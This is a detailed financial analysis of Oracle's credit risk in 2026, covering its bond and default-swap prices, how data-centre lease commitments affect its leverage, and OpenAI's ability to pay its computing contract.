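Oracle could borrow cheaply in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025) reported that investors placed nearly $88 billion of orders for the $18 billion of bonds it sold that month. By January, Oracle's bonds were trading like junk. They recovered on 2 February, when the company sold another $25 billion of bonds after promising to raise a similar amount of equity. Orders for that sale peaked at $129.45 billion, according to Informa Connect, and $108.64 billion remained after the banks lowered the spread, more than four times the amount on sale. Borrowers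 usually have to offer a slightly higher yield on new bonds than on their existing ones, but Oracle's new bonds yielded about one basis point less.

IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle's market access* (2026) called the order book the largest ever for a corporate bond, but Oracle's shares fell to a nine-month low. Bondholders welcomed the new equity because it would absorb losses before they did, while shareholders faced dilution.

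Oracle's bonds and shares moved in opposite directions again on 11 June. Mutua (2026), in *Oracle Bonds Rally as It Signals Disciplined Funding Outlook*, reported that spreads on two of Oracle's long bonds narrowed by 12 to 15 basis points while its shares tumbled. Oracle had just said it did not expect to sell more bonds in calendar 2026. Less than five months later it sold $10 billion of bonds, which gave bondholders a reason to be more sceptical of its next assurance about borrowing.

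Spreads widened in July. 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, gave a spread of 205 basis points for an Oracle bond due in 2036. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, put the yield on Oracle's ten-year bonds at about 6.5% that month. Subtracting the spread implies a government yield of roughly 4.45%, so more than two thirds of Oracle's yield was the return that any dollar borrower had to offer. The Next Web added that Oracle's yield was well above the average for BBB bonds and closer to the BB range. This comparison is more useful than the yield alone because the yields on all of those bonds include the same government yield.

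By August, Oracle's bonds yielded 7% to 8%, which Ranganathan described as normal for junk and contrasted with 2.5% to 3.5% for Alphabet and Amazon. That contrast exaggerates the difference, because the lower yields probably come from bonds in other currencies. Investors would not accept a lower yield on Alphabet's dollar bonds than on American government bonds of the same maturity. Default swaps, which give a fairer comparison, cost 215 basis points a year for Oracle at the time and about 80 for its peers.

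### The price Oracle paid in November

Prices in everyday trading can rest on a few small deals, but the notes of 2 November show what investors required before they would hand Oracle $10 billion. EconoTimes reported five fixed interest rates, or coupons:

| Year due | Coupon |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 7.000% |
| 2031 | 7.450% |
| 2033 | 7.850% |
| 2037 | 8.000% |
| 2046 | 8.650% |

The average coupon, weighted by the amount in each part, is almost 7.8%. Oracle expected to receive about $10 billion after costs, so the notes sold close to face value and their coupons are close to their yields.

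The banks running the sale first suggested a spread of about 360 basis points for the 2046 notes, according to 金融界. Banks usually start high and reduce the spread if orders are strong. In February, Oracle sold another bond due in 2046 at 170 basis points, down from the opening 200 recorded in Newsquawk's *Oracle (ORCL) announces USD-denominated eight-parter, according to Bloomberg*. A similar reduction in November would have left a spread of about 330.

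A final spread between 330 and 360 basis points would mean 20-year government bonds yielded between 5.05% and 5.35%. Government yields would then account for about 60% of the 8.65% coupon, so the coupon alone does not show that Oracle paid a junk price. The spread is better evidence because it excludes the government yield. The spread that banks first suggested for a 2046 bond rose by 160 basis points in nine months.

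Long bonds usually carry wider spreads than short ones, so it helps to compare Oracle's five-year notes. Five-year government bonds normally yield less than 20-year ones. If they did in November, the 7.45% coupon on the note due in 2031 included a spread of at least 210 basis points, compared with 75 on the five-year note of September 2025. That would mean Oracle was paying investors about three times as much for its credit risk as a year earlier, and perhaps more.

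The buyers soon lost money on paper. By 4 December Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47%. For a five-year note that pays 7.45% to yield that much, its price has to fall to about 96% of face value.

### From a swap price to a chance of default

A swap price implies a rough probability of default. Suppose an investor sells protection on $100 of Oracle's debt for $2.15 a year, the August price, and must cover the lender's loss if Oracle defaults. Traders conventionally assume that lenders recover 40% of their money, so the loss would be $60. The seller breaks even on average if the yearly chance of default is 2.15 / 60, or about 3.6%.

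The chance of a default within five years is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.036), or about 16%. The formula allows for only one default per company. At a spread of 300 basis points, which Oracle passed in the autumn, the yearly chance is 5% and the five-year chance is 22%.

| Date | Five-year CDS price (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | a little over 160 | about 13% |
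| 27 March 2026 | 198.18 | 15% |
| 17 July 2026 | 198.23 | 15% |
| 20 July 2026 | 203 | 16% |
| By 4 August 2026 | 215 | 16% |
| Late August 2026 | about 218 | 17% |
| Early October 2026 | about 320 | 23% |
| 25 November 2026 | 356 or 377 | 26% or 27% |
| About 30 November 2026 | 371 | 27% |
| 3 December 2026 | 363.60 | 26% |
| 4 December 2026 | 384.87 | 27% |

The March and 17 July prices, both records at the time, come from 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. The October price comes from 金融界, which reported that the cost had nearly doubled during the year; the figure for the start of 2026 is calculated from that rise. The late August figure is calculated from Duprey (2026), whose *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* reported a price of 377 basis points on 25 November, up 73% over three months.

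东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gave 356 for the same day. Such differences are common because dealers trade default swaps privately, and data companies collect quotes from different dealers at different times. A difference of 10 or 20 basis points between two rows of the table may therefore not reflect a real change in price if the rows use different data companies. The rise on 4 December is more reliable because 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026) took both the new price and the 21-point daily increase from Markit.

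The probabilities also depend on the assumed recovery. At the December price, a recovery of 20% implies a 21% chance of default within five years, and a recovery of 60% implies 38%. Lenders might recover more than 40%, because Oracle's software business would still be worth a lot in a bankruptcy. The implied chance of default would then be higher, since a smaller loss in a default justifies the same price only if default is more likely.

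### Why the implied probability is too high

Sellers of default insurance want a profit, and they want a larger one when losses are likely to come at a bad time. Companies tend to default together in recessions, when the sellers' other investments are also losing money. Part of the price is payment for that risk. The calculation assumes that sellers only break even, so it wrongly counts that part as expected defaults.

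In *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (2005), the economists John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White compared the default rates implied by bond prices with companies' actual default rates. For bonds rated Baa by Moody's, prices implied a default rate of about 2.4% a year, roughly five times the historical rate of 0.5%. For Ba bonds, the highest junk category, prices implied 5.1%, about twice the historical 2.4%.

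Applying these ratios to Oracle would lower the 27% chance of default implied by prices in early December to about 6% if Oracle resembles a typical Baa company, or 14% if it resembles a Ba one. The study used prices from two decades ago and averages over many companies, so neither number is a forecast. But even 6% would be high for an investment-grade borrower, since the historical default rate for Baa bonds in the study works out at a little over 2% in five years.

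The conversion works better for ranking companies, because much the same distortion applies to all of them. According to Duprey, protection on SpaceX cost 296 basis points on 25 November, less than on Oracle. Protection on CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, cost 1,314, which implies a 68% chance of default within five years. Investors clearly saw Oracle as much less risky than CoreWeave.

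Duprey also cited a report in International Financing Review that default-swap prices implied ratings "deep in junk territory" for Oracle and SpaceX. An implied rating is the grade whose companies usually have similar swap prices. 金融界 matched the October price of 320 basis points with a rating of BB or B. But an implied rating can fall without any change in a company's chance of default if investors start to demand a larger premium from it than from others with the same risk. Investors might do that to Oracle for several reasons.

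### New bonds, full portfolios and hedging

The simplest of those reasons is supply. If investors expect a company to sell a lot of new bonds, they may demand a higher yield on its existing ones, because the new bonds will compete for the same buyers. In February, TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* attributed much of the weakness in Oracle's bonds to expected borrowing, more than to any decline in its business. Their spreads had widened by 60 to 80 basis points since September 2025.

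The events of early 2026 support that explanation. On 2 February, investors learned how much Oracle would borrow and how much equity it would raise, but its data-centre plans became no safer. Its bonds rallied, and a measure of its credit risk fell by the most since April 2021, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). The rally in June also followed news about borrowing.

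Bond supply is a poor explanation for the series of records the swap price set in November. Once Oracle had sold its notes and called the sale its final capital raise, the fear of new bonds should have faded and the swap price should have fallen. Investors may not have believed Oracle, which had said in June that it expected no more bond sales that year. They also had to absorb borrowing by other companies. The February note from TwentyFour Asset Management cited a Bank of America survey that put expected hyperscaler bond sales in 2026 at about $190 billion.

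Many funds also limit how much of any one company's debt they may hold. Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of American investment-grade companies in July, which made it one of the largest non-financial borrowers in the index. A fund that can put at most 2% of its money into one company, and has reached that limit with Oracle, cannot buy more however high the yield. Oracle must then offer a yield high enough to attract investors who would not normally buy its bonds. These limits can keep Oracle's spread above that of a smaller company with the same chance of default, but they change slowly, so they cannot explain why the swap price rose by three quarters between late August and early December.

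Investors and lenders can buy default swaps on Oracle without owning any of its debt. A bank that has lent money to build one of Oracle's data centres can use them to offset its losses if Oracle stops paying rent. An investor with large holdings of AI shares can buy them as protection against a collapse in AI spending. TwentyFour Asset Management expected investors to keep using Oracle's shares and default swaps to bet on OpenAI's success. Heavy buying of this kind raises the price of protection even if nobody has become more worried about Oracle itself.

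Hedging can account for only part of the rise in the price of Oracle's default swaps, because its bond spreads rose too. If hedging were the main cause, the swaps would have become much more expensive than the bond spreads justified, and the available prices do not show that. On 20 July the swap cost 203 basis points and the 2036 bond had a spread of 205. Subtracting the 4 December swap price from that day's 8.47% yield on the 2031 bonds leaves about 4.6%, a plausible government yield, which suggests that the bond spread was also close to the swap price then. Investors who lent Oracle money by buying the November notes also required a wide spread.

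Default risk, the remaining explanation, probably accounts for more of the rise in the autumn than of the weakness in early 2026. The swap price jumped on 4 December after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, and Oracle's shares fell 7.8% the same day. The news concerned a customer's ability to pay and did not directly affect Oracle's bond sales or funds' limits. Prices had also weakened in July when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. 赵 reported that the release had raised fears of stronger competition for OpenAI.

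Bond supply and default risk also overlap, because a company that borrows more has more to repay. An investor who demands a higher yield when the company issues new bonds may be responding sensibly to a weaker borrower.

### How well prices predict downgrades

Default-swap prices often rise before an agency downgrades a borrower. Hull, Predescu and White tested this in *The Relationship Between Credit Default Swap Spreads, Bond Yields, and Credit Rating Announcements* (2004), using Moody's announcements from 1998 to 2002. About 43% of the downgrades were among the quarter of cases with the largest price increases, compared with the 25% or so expected if prices had contained no useful information. Prices therefore helped to predict downgrades, but more than half of the downgrades came without an unusually large increase.

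False alarms are common for a different reason. Few companies lose their investment-grade rating in any one year. Suppose that, of 1,000 companies rated one notch above junk, 70 will fall to junk within a year. A warning based on prices flags 50 of those 70, but also 100 of the 930 that will keep their rating. Only a third of the 150 flagged companies become junk, even though the warning catches most of the falls and is wrong about only about one in nine of the safe companies.

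A high default-swap price has been a false alarm for Oracle at least once. The price rose during the 2008 financial crisis, as investors worried about almost every company at once, but Oracle kept its investment-grade rating and paid its debts. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026) reported that the price at the end of November, 371 basis points, was almost twice its 2008 level.

In 2026, bond and default-swap prices correctly indicated that Oracle's rating would fall, but they have so far overstated the size of the fall. The swap price reached 198 basis points in March, more than three months before S&P cut the rating, and was barely higher a week after the cut, so investors had evidently expected it. Oracle's bonds traded like junk in January, but almost eleven months later all three agencies still rated the company investment grade.

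Investors' view of Oracle also changed sharply in nine months, a short time in the life of a 20-year bond. In February they competed to buy Oracle debt due in 2046 at a spread of 170 basis points, and by November the banks were offering about twice that spread. New information justified some change, above all the cash deficit and lease commitments that Oracle disclosed in June. But a rating agency that had followed prices would have raised its opinion of Oracle in February and then had to reverse it within months.

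The increase since August is harder to dismiss than January's because it is larger, has lasted for months, and continued after Oracle raised $20 billion and Moody's and Fitch confirmed their ratings. Like Refinitiv's model, it suggests that another downgrade is more likely than an upgrade. It is much weaker evidence that Oracle will default or that the company belongs low on the junk scale.

High yields can also help cause the downgrade that investors fear. Oracle's annualized interest expense in the August quarter was about 4.4% of its debt, compared with an average of almost 7.8% on the November notes. If Oracle eventually had to refinance all its roughly $135 billion of debt at the November rates, its interest bill would rise by about $4.5 billion a year. The increase would come slowly, because Oracle's bonds mature over several decades, but every bond it replaces at these rates will reduce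 its free cash flow.

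## How the data-centre leases change the size of Oracle's debt

Estimates of Oracle's leverage in 2026 range from 3.6 to about 13, mostly because analysts differ in how they count the rent on data centres that Oracle has not yet begun to use. That rent totalled about $260 billion in May and, according to EconoTimes, $288 billion by the end of August. Oracle will have to pay it, but none of it counts as debt in Oracle's accounts yet.

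### When a lease becomes a debt

Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease when the landlord makes the property available, which can be years after signing. Until then, the tenant mentions the promised rent only in the notes to its accounts. David Gonzales of Moody's told Fortune (2026) that the large data-centre companies still had a liability, though it was "yet to be on the balance sheet". The practice is normal in the industry. 9fin, a credit news service, reported $329.1 billion of such commitments at Microsoft.

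When the lease begins, the tenant records a debt equal to the present value of the rent, which is the sum that, invested at a chosen interest rate, would exactly cover every payment. If Larkfield, the invented server company, rents a data centre for 17 years at $100 million a year, the payments total $1,700 million. At 5.7%, the average rate on Oracle's existing property leases, their present value is about $1,070 million.

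Before the lease begins, Larkfield owes $1,600 million and has EBITDA of $400 million, so its leverage is 4. On the first day of the lease, its debt rises to $2,670 million, but the new site has earned nothing yet, so leverage rises to 6.7. If the site later brings in $250 million a year before rent, leverage falls back to 4.1. Larkfield would therefore look much worse to an analyst on the first day than a year later.

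Oracle began leases worth about $23 billion in fiscal 2026, and by May 2026 its balance sheet included $37.9 billion of lease debt. It also owed $260 billion of future rent on leases that had not yet begun, with a present value of about $164 billion if those leases average 17 years. Oracle expected them to begin by fiscal 2029, so they would add roughly $55 billion of lease debt a year, more than twice as much as in fiscal 2026.

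Gonzales and Drake (2026) warn in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* that reported commitments can also be too low. A company leaves out the rent for a renewal period unless it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Meta signed a $12.3 billion lease for four years, with options to extend it to 20, so its reported commitment leaves out most of the rent it may eventually pay. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years from the start, so its total looks worse partly because it includes more of the future rent.

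### From 4.3 times EBITDA to 13

Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was 4.3 times its EBITDA, which implies an EBITDA of about $30 billion. Adding the full $260 billion in data-centre leases gives $389.5 billion, or about 13 times EBITDA. That ratio is misleading because it counts rent due in the 2040s as if Oracle owed it today and compares the cost of future data centres with the earnings of existing ones.

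Discounting the rent deals with the first problem. If Oracle paid the $260 billion evenly over 15 years, the payments would have a present value of $172 billion at a discount rate of 5.7%. Over 19 years, the present value would be $156 billion.

| Measure of leverage, May 2026 unless stated | Debt | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| S&P's estimate | – | 3.6 |
| Bonds and loans only | $129.5 billion | 4.3 |
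| S&P's limit for BBB- | – | 4.5 |
| Adding leases that had begun | $167 billion | 5.1 |
| Dubitsky's estimate, November 2026 | – | 9.3 |
| Bonds and loans plus future leases, discounted | $286 billion to $302 billion | 9.5 to 10 |
| Bonds and loans plus future leases, undiscounted | $390 billion | 13 |

The 5.1 figure uses EBITDA before deducting $2.8 billion of rent, because leases counted as debt should not also reduce earnings. Counting all the future leases at their present value against today's earnings gives a figure close to Dubitsky's 9.3. Discounting the leases at 7.8%, the average coupon on Oracle's November notes, would put leverage between 8.7 and 9.3. If lenders trusted Oracle less and charged it a higher rate, its lease debt would look smaller, although the rent would be the same.

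The second problem is that the new sites should also earn money, which discounting does not account for. If all the leases have begun by 2029 and Oracle's bonds and loans are still about $135 billion, adding the discounted value of the existing leases and the $288 billion promised by August would bring its debt to about $355 billion. To keep leverage at 4.5, Oracle would need EBITDA before rent of about $79 billion. That is 44% of the $180 billion of revenue that Fitch expects in 2029, compared with 49% of revenue in fiscal 2026.

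Oracle can therefore carry the leases if revenue matches Fitch's forecast, even with a somewhat lower margin. But if the margin stayed at 49%, a revenue shortfall of just over 10% would push leverage above 4.5. The comparison with S&P's limit is rough because S&P adjusts both debt and EBITDA in its own way.

### What the agencies add, and when

S&P's estimate that Oracle's debt was 3.6 times its EBITDA in May cannot include the $260 billion of future leases that, according to PPC Land, S&P added to the debt. Counting only the leases that had begun gives a ratio much closer to S&P's. Oracle's bonds, loans and existing lease debt, minus $31.9 billion of cash and securities, came to $135.5 billion. For that to be 3.6 times EBITDA, EBITDA would have to be about $38 billion. Oracle's EBITDA before rent was about $33 billion, and adding back the cost of the shares it gives to staff could account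 for most of the $5 billion gap.

S&P's forecasts for later years seem to include many of the new leases. Koharki's comparison implies that S&P expects debt of about $275 billion in 2028 after deducting cash, while S&P's cash-flow forecasts imply only about $190 billion of bonds and loans. S&P cannot be adding the full $260 billion of leases undiscounted, because debt would then total $450 billion, and leverage of 4.4 would require EBITDA of about 71% of the revenue S&P expects that year. With debt of $275 billion, the required EBITDA margin is 43%, close to Oracle's current margin.

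Most likely, S&P adds each lease at its present value when the lease begins, and PPC Land was describing the forecasts. S&P's measure would then be sensitive to opening dates. A lease worth $5 billion that began just before the end of fiscal 2027 would add more than 0.1 to leverage before the site had earned anything, enough to take S&P's projected peak above its limit, at least briefly. In August S&P Global Ratings listed the treatment of contractual commitments among the issues it was monitoring at the hyperscalers, so its method may change.

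Moody's explains its method more openly. When a lease begins, it adds the lease's discounted value to debt and treats the rent as interest, according to Gonzales and Drake. It may add more if it thinks the company will probably pay more than the reported liability. Moody's leverage figure for Oracle already exceeded 4 in May 2025, according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion*. S&P's figure was about 3.3 at the time. Fitch has one limit for leverage without rents and a higher one for leverage with them. A data centre on which Oracle has yet to pay rent should have little effect on either measure.

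The agencies and Dubitsky therefore disagree largely about when to count the leases as debt. The agencies wait until a site can start earning, which is the fairer way to calculate a ratio of debt to earnings. Dubitsky's method gives an earlier warning, because Oracle has already signed the leases and may not be able to get out of them if earnings disappoint.

Not all of Oracle's commitments belong in the same total, however. KBRA, another rating agency, recommended in August that analysts examine debt-like payments, capacity contracts and guarantees separately, and Oracle has some of each. After May 2026 it committed to buy $19 billion of cloud equipment over five years. Some of that spending is probably already in its capital expenditure forecasts, so adding it to debt could count it twice. In December 2025 CreditSights noticed a $10 billion commitment for cloud capacity and suspected that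 Oracle was renting computing power from another provider. Oracle had also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, which was due in September 2026.

The agencies differ in how they treat guarantees. IFR reported that S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for Meta's guarantee to cover any fall in a data centre's value, because an appraisal had put the value well above the guaranteed amount. Moody's has said it may add such guarantees to a company's debt if it expects the company will have to pay.

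### Leases that last longer than customer contracts

S&P's Andrew Chang called the mismatch between Oracle's long leases and its shorter customer contracts a key risk. If the $288 billion of leases average 17 years and every customer leaves after five, Oracle would still owe about $200 billion in rent, or about $17 billion a year over the remaining 12 years. Some customers have probably committed for longer, since Oracle expected about a fifth of its May backlog to become revenue more than five years later. Part of that revenue, though, may come from contracts that start late.

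Larkfield, which made a total profit of $250 million on its five-year contract, shows what could happen when a customer leaves. Suppose $30 million of its $80 million in yearly running costs was rent on a 17-year lease, and the next customer will pay only $150 million a year, 60% of the $250 million a year the first paid. The table shows Larkfield's total profit or loss over the second five years, in millions of dollars.

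| What happens after year five | Old chips still usable | New chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| A customer pays the original price | +850 | +250 |
| A customer pays 60% of the original price | +350 | -250 |
| The site stands empty | -150 | -150 |

At 60% of the original price, Larkfield still does well if the customer accepts the old chips, because it has already paid for them. If it has to buy new chips for another $600 million, it loses everything it made on the first contract and would do better to leave the building empty and pay only the rent. Whatever it does, it will owe another $210 million of rent after year ten.

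The result depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. Gonzales and Drake put the useful life of a data centre's main equipment at four to six years, so many of Oracle's chips would become obsolete at about the time the first contracts end. Renewing a contract could then require another large investment. Older chips may still be good enough for less demanding work, but Oracle would probably have to charge less for them.

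Because Oracle could refuse to buy new chips for an unprofitable site, its loss there would be limited to the remaining rent and the cost of maintaining the building. Even so, $17 billion a year is more than Oracle's total free cash flow in fiscal 2024. The pressure would come in the 2030s, long after the fiscal 2029 test that S&P's rating depends on.

### How much protection Oracle has

In July 2025, Oracle indicated that it would commit to new leases only after securing orders to support them, according to the same article on Moody's outlook. This protects Oracle during the first customer contract if the customer pays, but it doesn't cover the ten or more years of rent due after that contract ends.

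Oracle can also offer an empty site to its other cloud customers. It has recently resold capacity at higher prices, which suggests that this would be easy today, but it might be much harder in the 2030s. In *Investor sentiment toward hyperscalers and data center infrastructure remains constructive but cautious*, a summary of S&P's conversations with investors, Alvarez (2026) reported growing doubts about whether one tenant's data centre would suit another. A site designed more closely around one AI company's needs may cost more to adapt.

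Some of the leases Oracle already uses include options to end them early. If the new leases have similar options, Oracle could owe less than $288 billion, but it has not published the new leases' terms. Dubitsky, however, raised the possibility that customers could get out of their contracts in ways that Oracle could not get out of its leases.

Leasing makes Oracle's finances easier to manage during the expansion but harder to repair if demand later falls. If Oracle had built the data centres itself, it would have had to borrow far more, and the debt would have appeared on its balance sheet during construction. But an owner whose customer leaves can at least sell the building, even if many others are for sale. Moody's has pointed out that Oracle cannot sell a leased site.

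### Late openings and nervous lenders

The effect of a late data centre on Oracle depends on the cause of the delay. If the landlord finishes the building late, the lease starts late, which delays both Oracle's rent and its revenue. If the building is ready but the power or chips are not, Oracle may have to pay rent on a site that earns nothing. Either delay would make it harder for Oracle to achieve positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.

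TechRadar quoted Oracle's forecast that the leases it had signed by November 2025 would generally begin by fiscal 2028. Six months later, Oracle gave fiscal 2029 as the end of the period. The later date doesn't prove that any site is late, because Oracle had signed more leases in the meantime. Dubitsky found that only one of the five main campuses was running in November 2026, with about 8% of the planned capacity. This doesn't prove a delay either, since Oracle had never expected all five to be open by then, but it does show how much construction remains and how little experience Oracle has of running these sites at full size.

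Access to electricity is one possible obstacle. A few weeks before the July downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data-centre operators in the area served by the power company We Energies, Milwaukee NNS reported. Such rules protect a utility and its other customers if a data centre fails to pay. They can also make power more expensive or slower to obtain for an operator with weak credit.

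Developers also have to raise money before they can finish the buildings, and their lenders rely on Oracle to pay its rent. In September, Insider Monkey's *Oracle’s AI Expansion Faces a New Test as Data Center Costs Rise* described growing scrutiny of about $18 billion of loans for Project Jupiter, a data centre in New Mexico. Dubitsky wrote in November that the loans had traded at 90 cents on the dollar. He called this "near distressed levels", which is an exaggeration, since traders usually call loans distressed only below about 80 cents. But the 10% discount suggests that lenders would want higher interest on the next project, which a developer would try to recover through the rent.

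In December 2025, concerns about Oracle's spending commitments and rising debt led the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to back out of funding a $10 billion Oracle data centre intended for OpenAI, according to the Financial Times. Ranganathan reports that Blue Owl told Reuters its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt. Blue Owl knows its own reasons best, but it also has an interest in staying on good terms with a large data-centre tenant, so its denial does not settle why it withdrew.

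## Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI has promised about half of the revenue in Oracle's backlog. It can probably find the money to pay its bills through 2027. Its ability to pay is less certain from 2028 to 2030, when it expects to use even more cash and S&P expects Oracle's finances to recover.

### OpenAI's share of the backlog

Oracle publishes the size of its backlog but does not name the customers behind it. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but Dubitsky points out that they do not require the same for backlog. All figures for OpenAI's share are therefore estimates. For example, S&P estimated it at about $320 billion in May 2026, and Dubitsky at about $300 billion in August.

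These estimates are close, but both may draw on press reports of a $300 billion contract. Oracle's accounts provide better evidence. Its backlog rose from $138 billion in May 2025 to $455 billion in August 2025, and Oracle and OpenAI announced their largest agreement in that quarter. Other customers may account for some of the $317 billion increase, but it is hard to explain without a contract worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

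Dubitsky quotes S&P as saying that OpenAI could provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028, and a larger share by fiscal 2030. Koharki's figures imply that S&P expects Oracle's revenue to be about $144 billion in 2028. A third of that is $48 billion, more than OpenAI expects to receive from all its customers in 2026.

### What is known about the contract

On 22 July 2025 OpenAI announced that it and Oracle would develop 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build AI infrastructure in the United States. With a campus already under construction in Abilene, Texas, the partnership's total came to more than 5 gigawatts and 2 million chips, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

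Oracle and OpenAI have not published their contract. Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal*, values it at $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the contract would start in 2027. OpenAI already uses the Abilene campus, where it trained its Astra-6 model.

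OpenAI's bills will probably start well below $60 billion a year and rise as Oracle opens more sites. The reported terms come to about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, so revenue of $48 billion would require about 3.6 gigawatts in use. In November 2026 Abilene was nearly complete, and the next large campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, was still waiting for racks of Nvidia chips. Delays at these sites would give OpenAI more time to find the money but would also postpone the revenue Oracle needs by fiscal 2029.

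OpenAI's rights to end the contract are not public either. Accounting rules provide some reassurance, because a company can count a contract as backlog only for the period in which both sides have enforceable obligations. If OpenAI could leave at any time without a substantial penalty, Oracle should not have included the later years. But an enforceable contract does not ensure that OpenAI can pay. If OpenAI filed for bankruptcy in the United States, it could reject the contract, and Oracle would have to claim damages alongside other creditors.

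OpenAI's contract may also not require it to pay Oracle in advance. PPC Land reported that only Oracle's recent contracts require prepayments, and Oracle signed its main agreement with OpenAI before it received any long-dated prepayments. If OpenAI does not pay in advance, Oracle has to use its own money to buy the chips for its largest customer.

### OpenAI's revenue and cash use

OpenAI's revenue has grown almost tenfold in two years, but its spending has grown faster. The table combines its results with forecasts it has given investors.

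| Year | Revenue | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | – |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 2026 (expected) | $35 billion | $45 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $105 billion | $40 billion |
| 2028 to 2030 (implied) | – | $193 billion in total |

The revenue for 2024 and 2025 comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and the cash burn for 2025 comes from Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported the cash forecasts for 2026 and 2027. The 2026 forecast was about 80% higher than OpenAI's previous one. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

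OpenAI's cash-burn forecasts should already include what it expects to pay Oracle, because cash burn is the shortfall after suppliers have been paid. Revenue of $105 billion and cash burn of $40 billion in 2027 imply total spending of about $145 billion, compared with $80 billion in 2026. Paying Oracle the full $60 billion would use about two fifths of the 2027 total.

OpenAI has an ambitious forecast for 2027. It expects revenue to triple, after growing 2.7 times in 2026 from a much smaller base. By early December it had reportedly missed its goal for the fourth quarter by nearly 20%. A 20% miss in 2027 would reduce revenue by $21 billion and raise OpenAI's cash burn to about $61 billion if it did not cut spending. If revenue only doubled, the burn would be about $75 billion.

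OpenAI could still pay for two such years with money that investors have already promised. In February it announced $110 billion of investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The round reached $122 billion in March. That would cover the expected burn of $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 with $37 billion to spare. If revenue only doubled in 2027, it would just about cover both years. These calculations assume that investors pay the full amount in time. OpenAI's efforts to raise more in the autumn suggest that it did not think the March money was enough.

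Paying looks harder in the later years. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI projected in July that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. The July projection may be out of date, because OpenAI's spending accelerated afterwards. But on these numbers, OpenAI would need the most outside money in the years when Oracle has promised its lenders positive free cash flow.

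OpenAI also has to pay suppliers other than Oracle. Its estimate of its total computing bill rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) put OpenAI's commitments through 2030 at $750 billion. Most of that money would go to companies other than Oracle.

### The November funding round and the delayed listing

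OpenAI raised $11 billion as the initial part of a funding round, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the total could reach $20 billion within weeks. By 12 November the round had reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC figure in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Dubitsky wrote that OpenAI had sought at least $30 billion but closed a round of just $11 billion on 6 November. He was right that OpenAI had lowered its ambitions but wrong that the round had closed.

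Reports differ on OpenAI's original fundraising target. Reuters reported up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Bloomberg reported at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. On 2 December OpenAI was still trying to complete the smaller $20 billion round and had given investors more time.

Even the full $20 billion would cover less than six months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. But investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, almost 50% more than the $852 billion of March. Since they still want its shares at that price, the company can raise money by accepting a lower one, although it may be reluctant to do so.

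Selling shares to the public would give OpenAI access to much larger sums. In June it was preparing a confidential filing for a listing at a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). By July it had postponed the listing to 2027, The Decoder reported, and in September it turned to private investors instead. Two investors have since told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless opinion of AI companies improves quickly.

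Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November. A share sale of similar size would cover just over half of the $193 billion that OpenAI seems to need from 2028 to 2030. But Anthropic's operating loss in the latest quarter was $567 million, a small fraction of OpenAI's, so its listing does not prove that public investors would put as much money into OpenAI.

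Borrowing is a weaker alternative for OpenAI because it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes its debt expensive. Lenders also had trouble valuing OpenAI's shares when SoftBank offered them as collateral, and SoftBank had to cut the planned loan from $10 billion to $6 billion.

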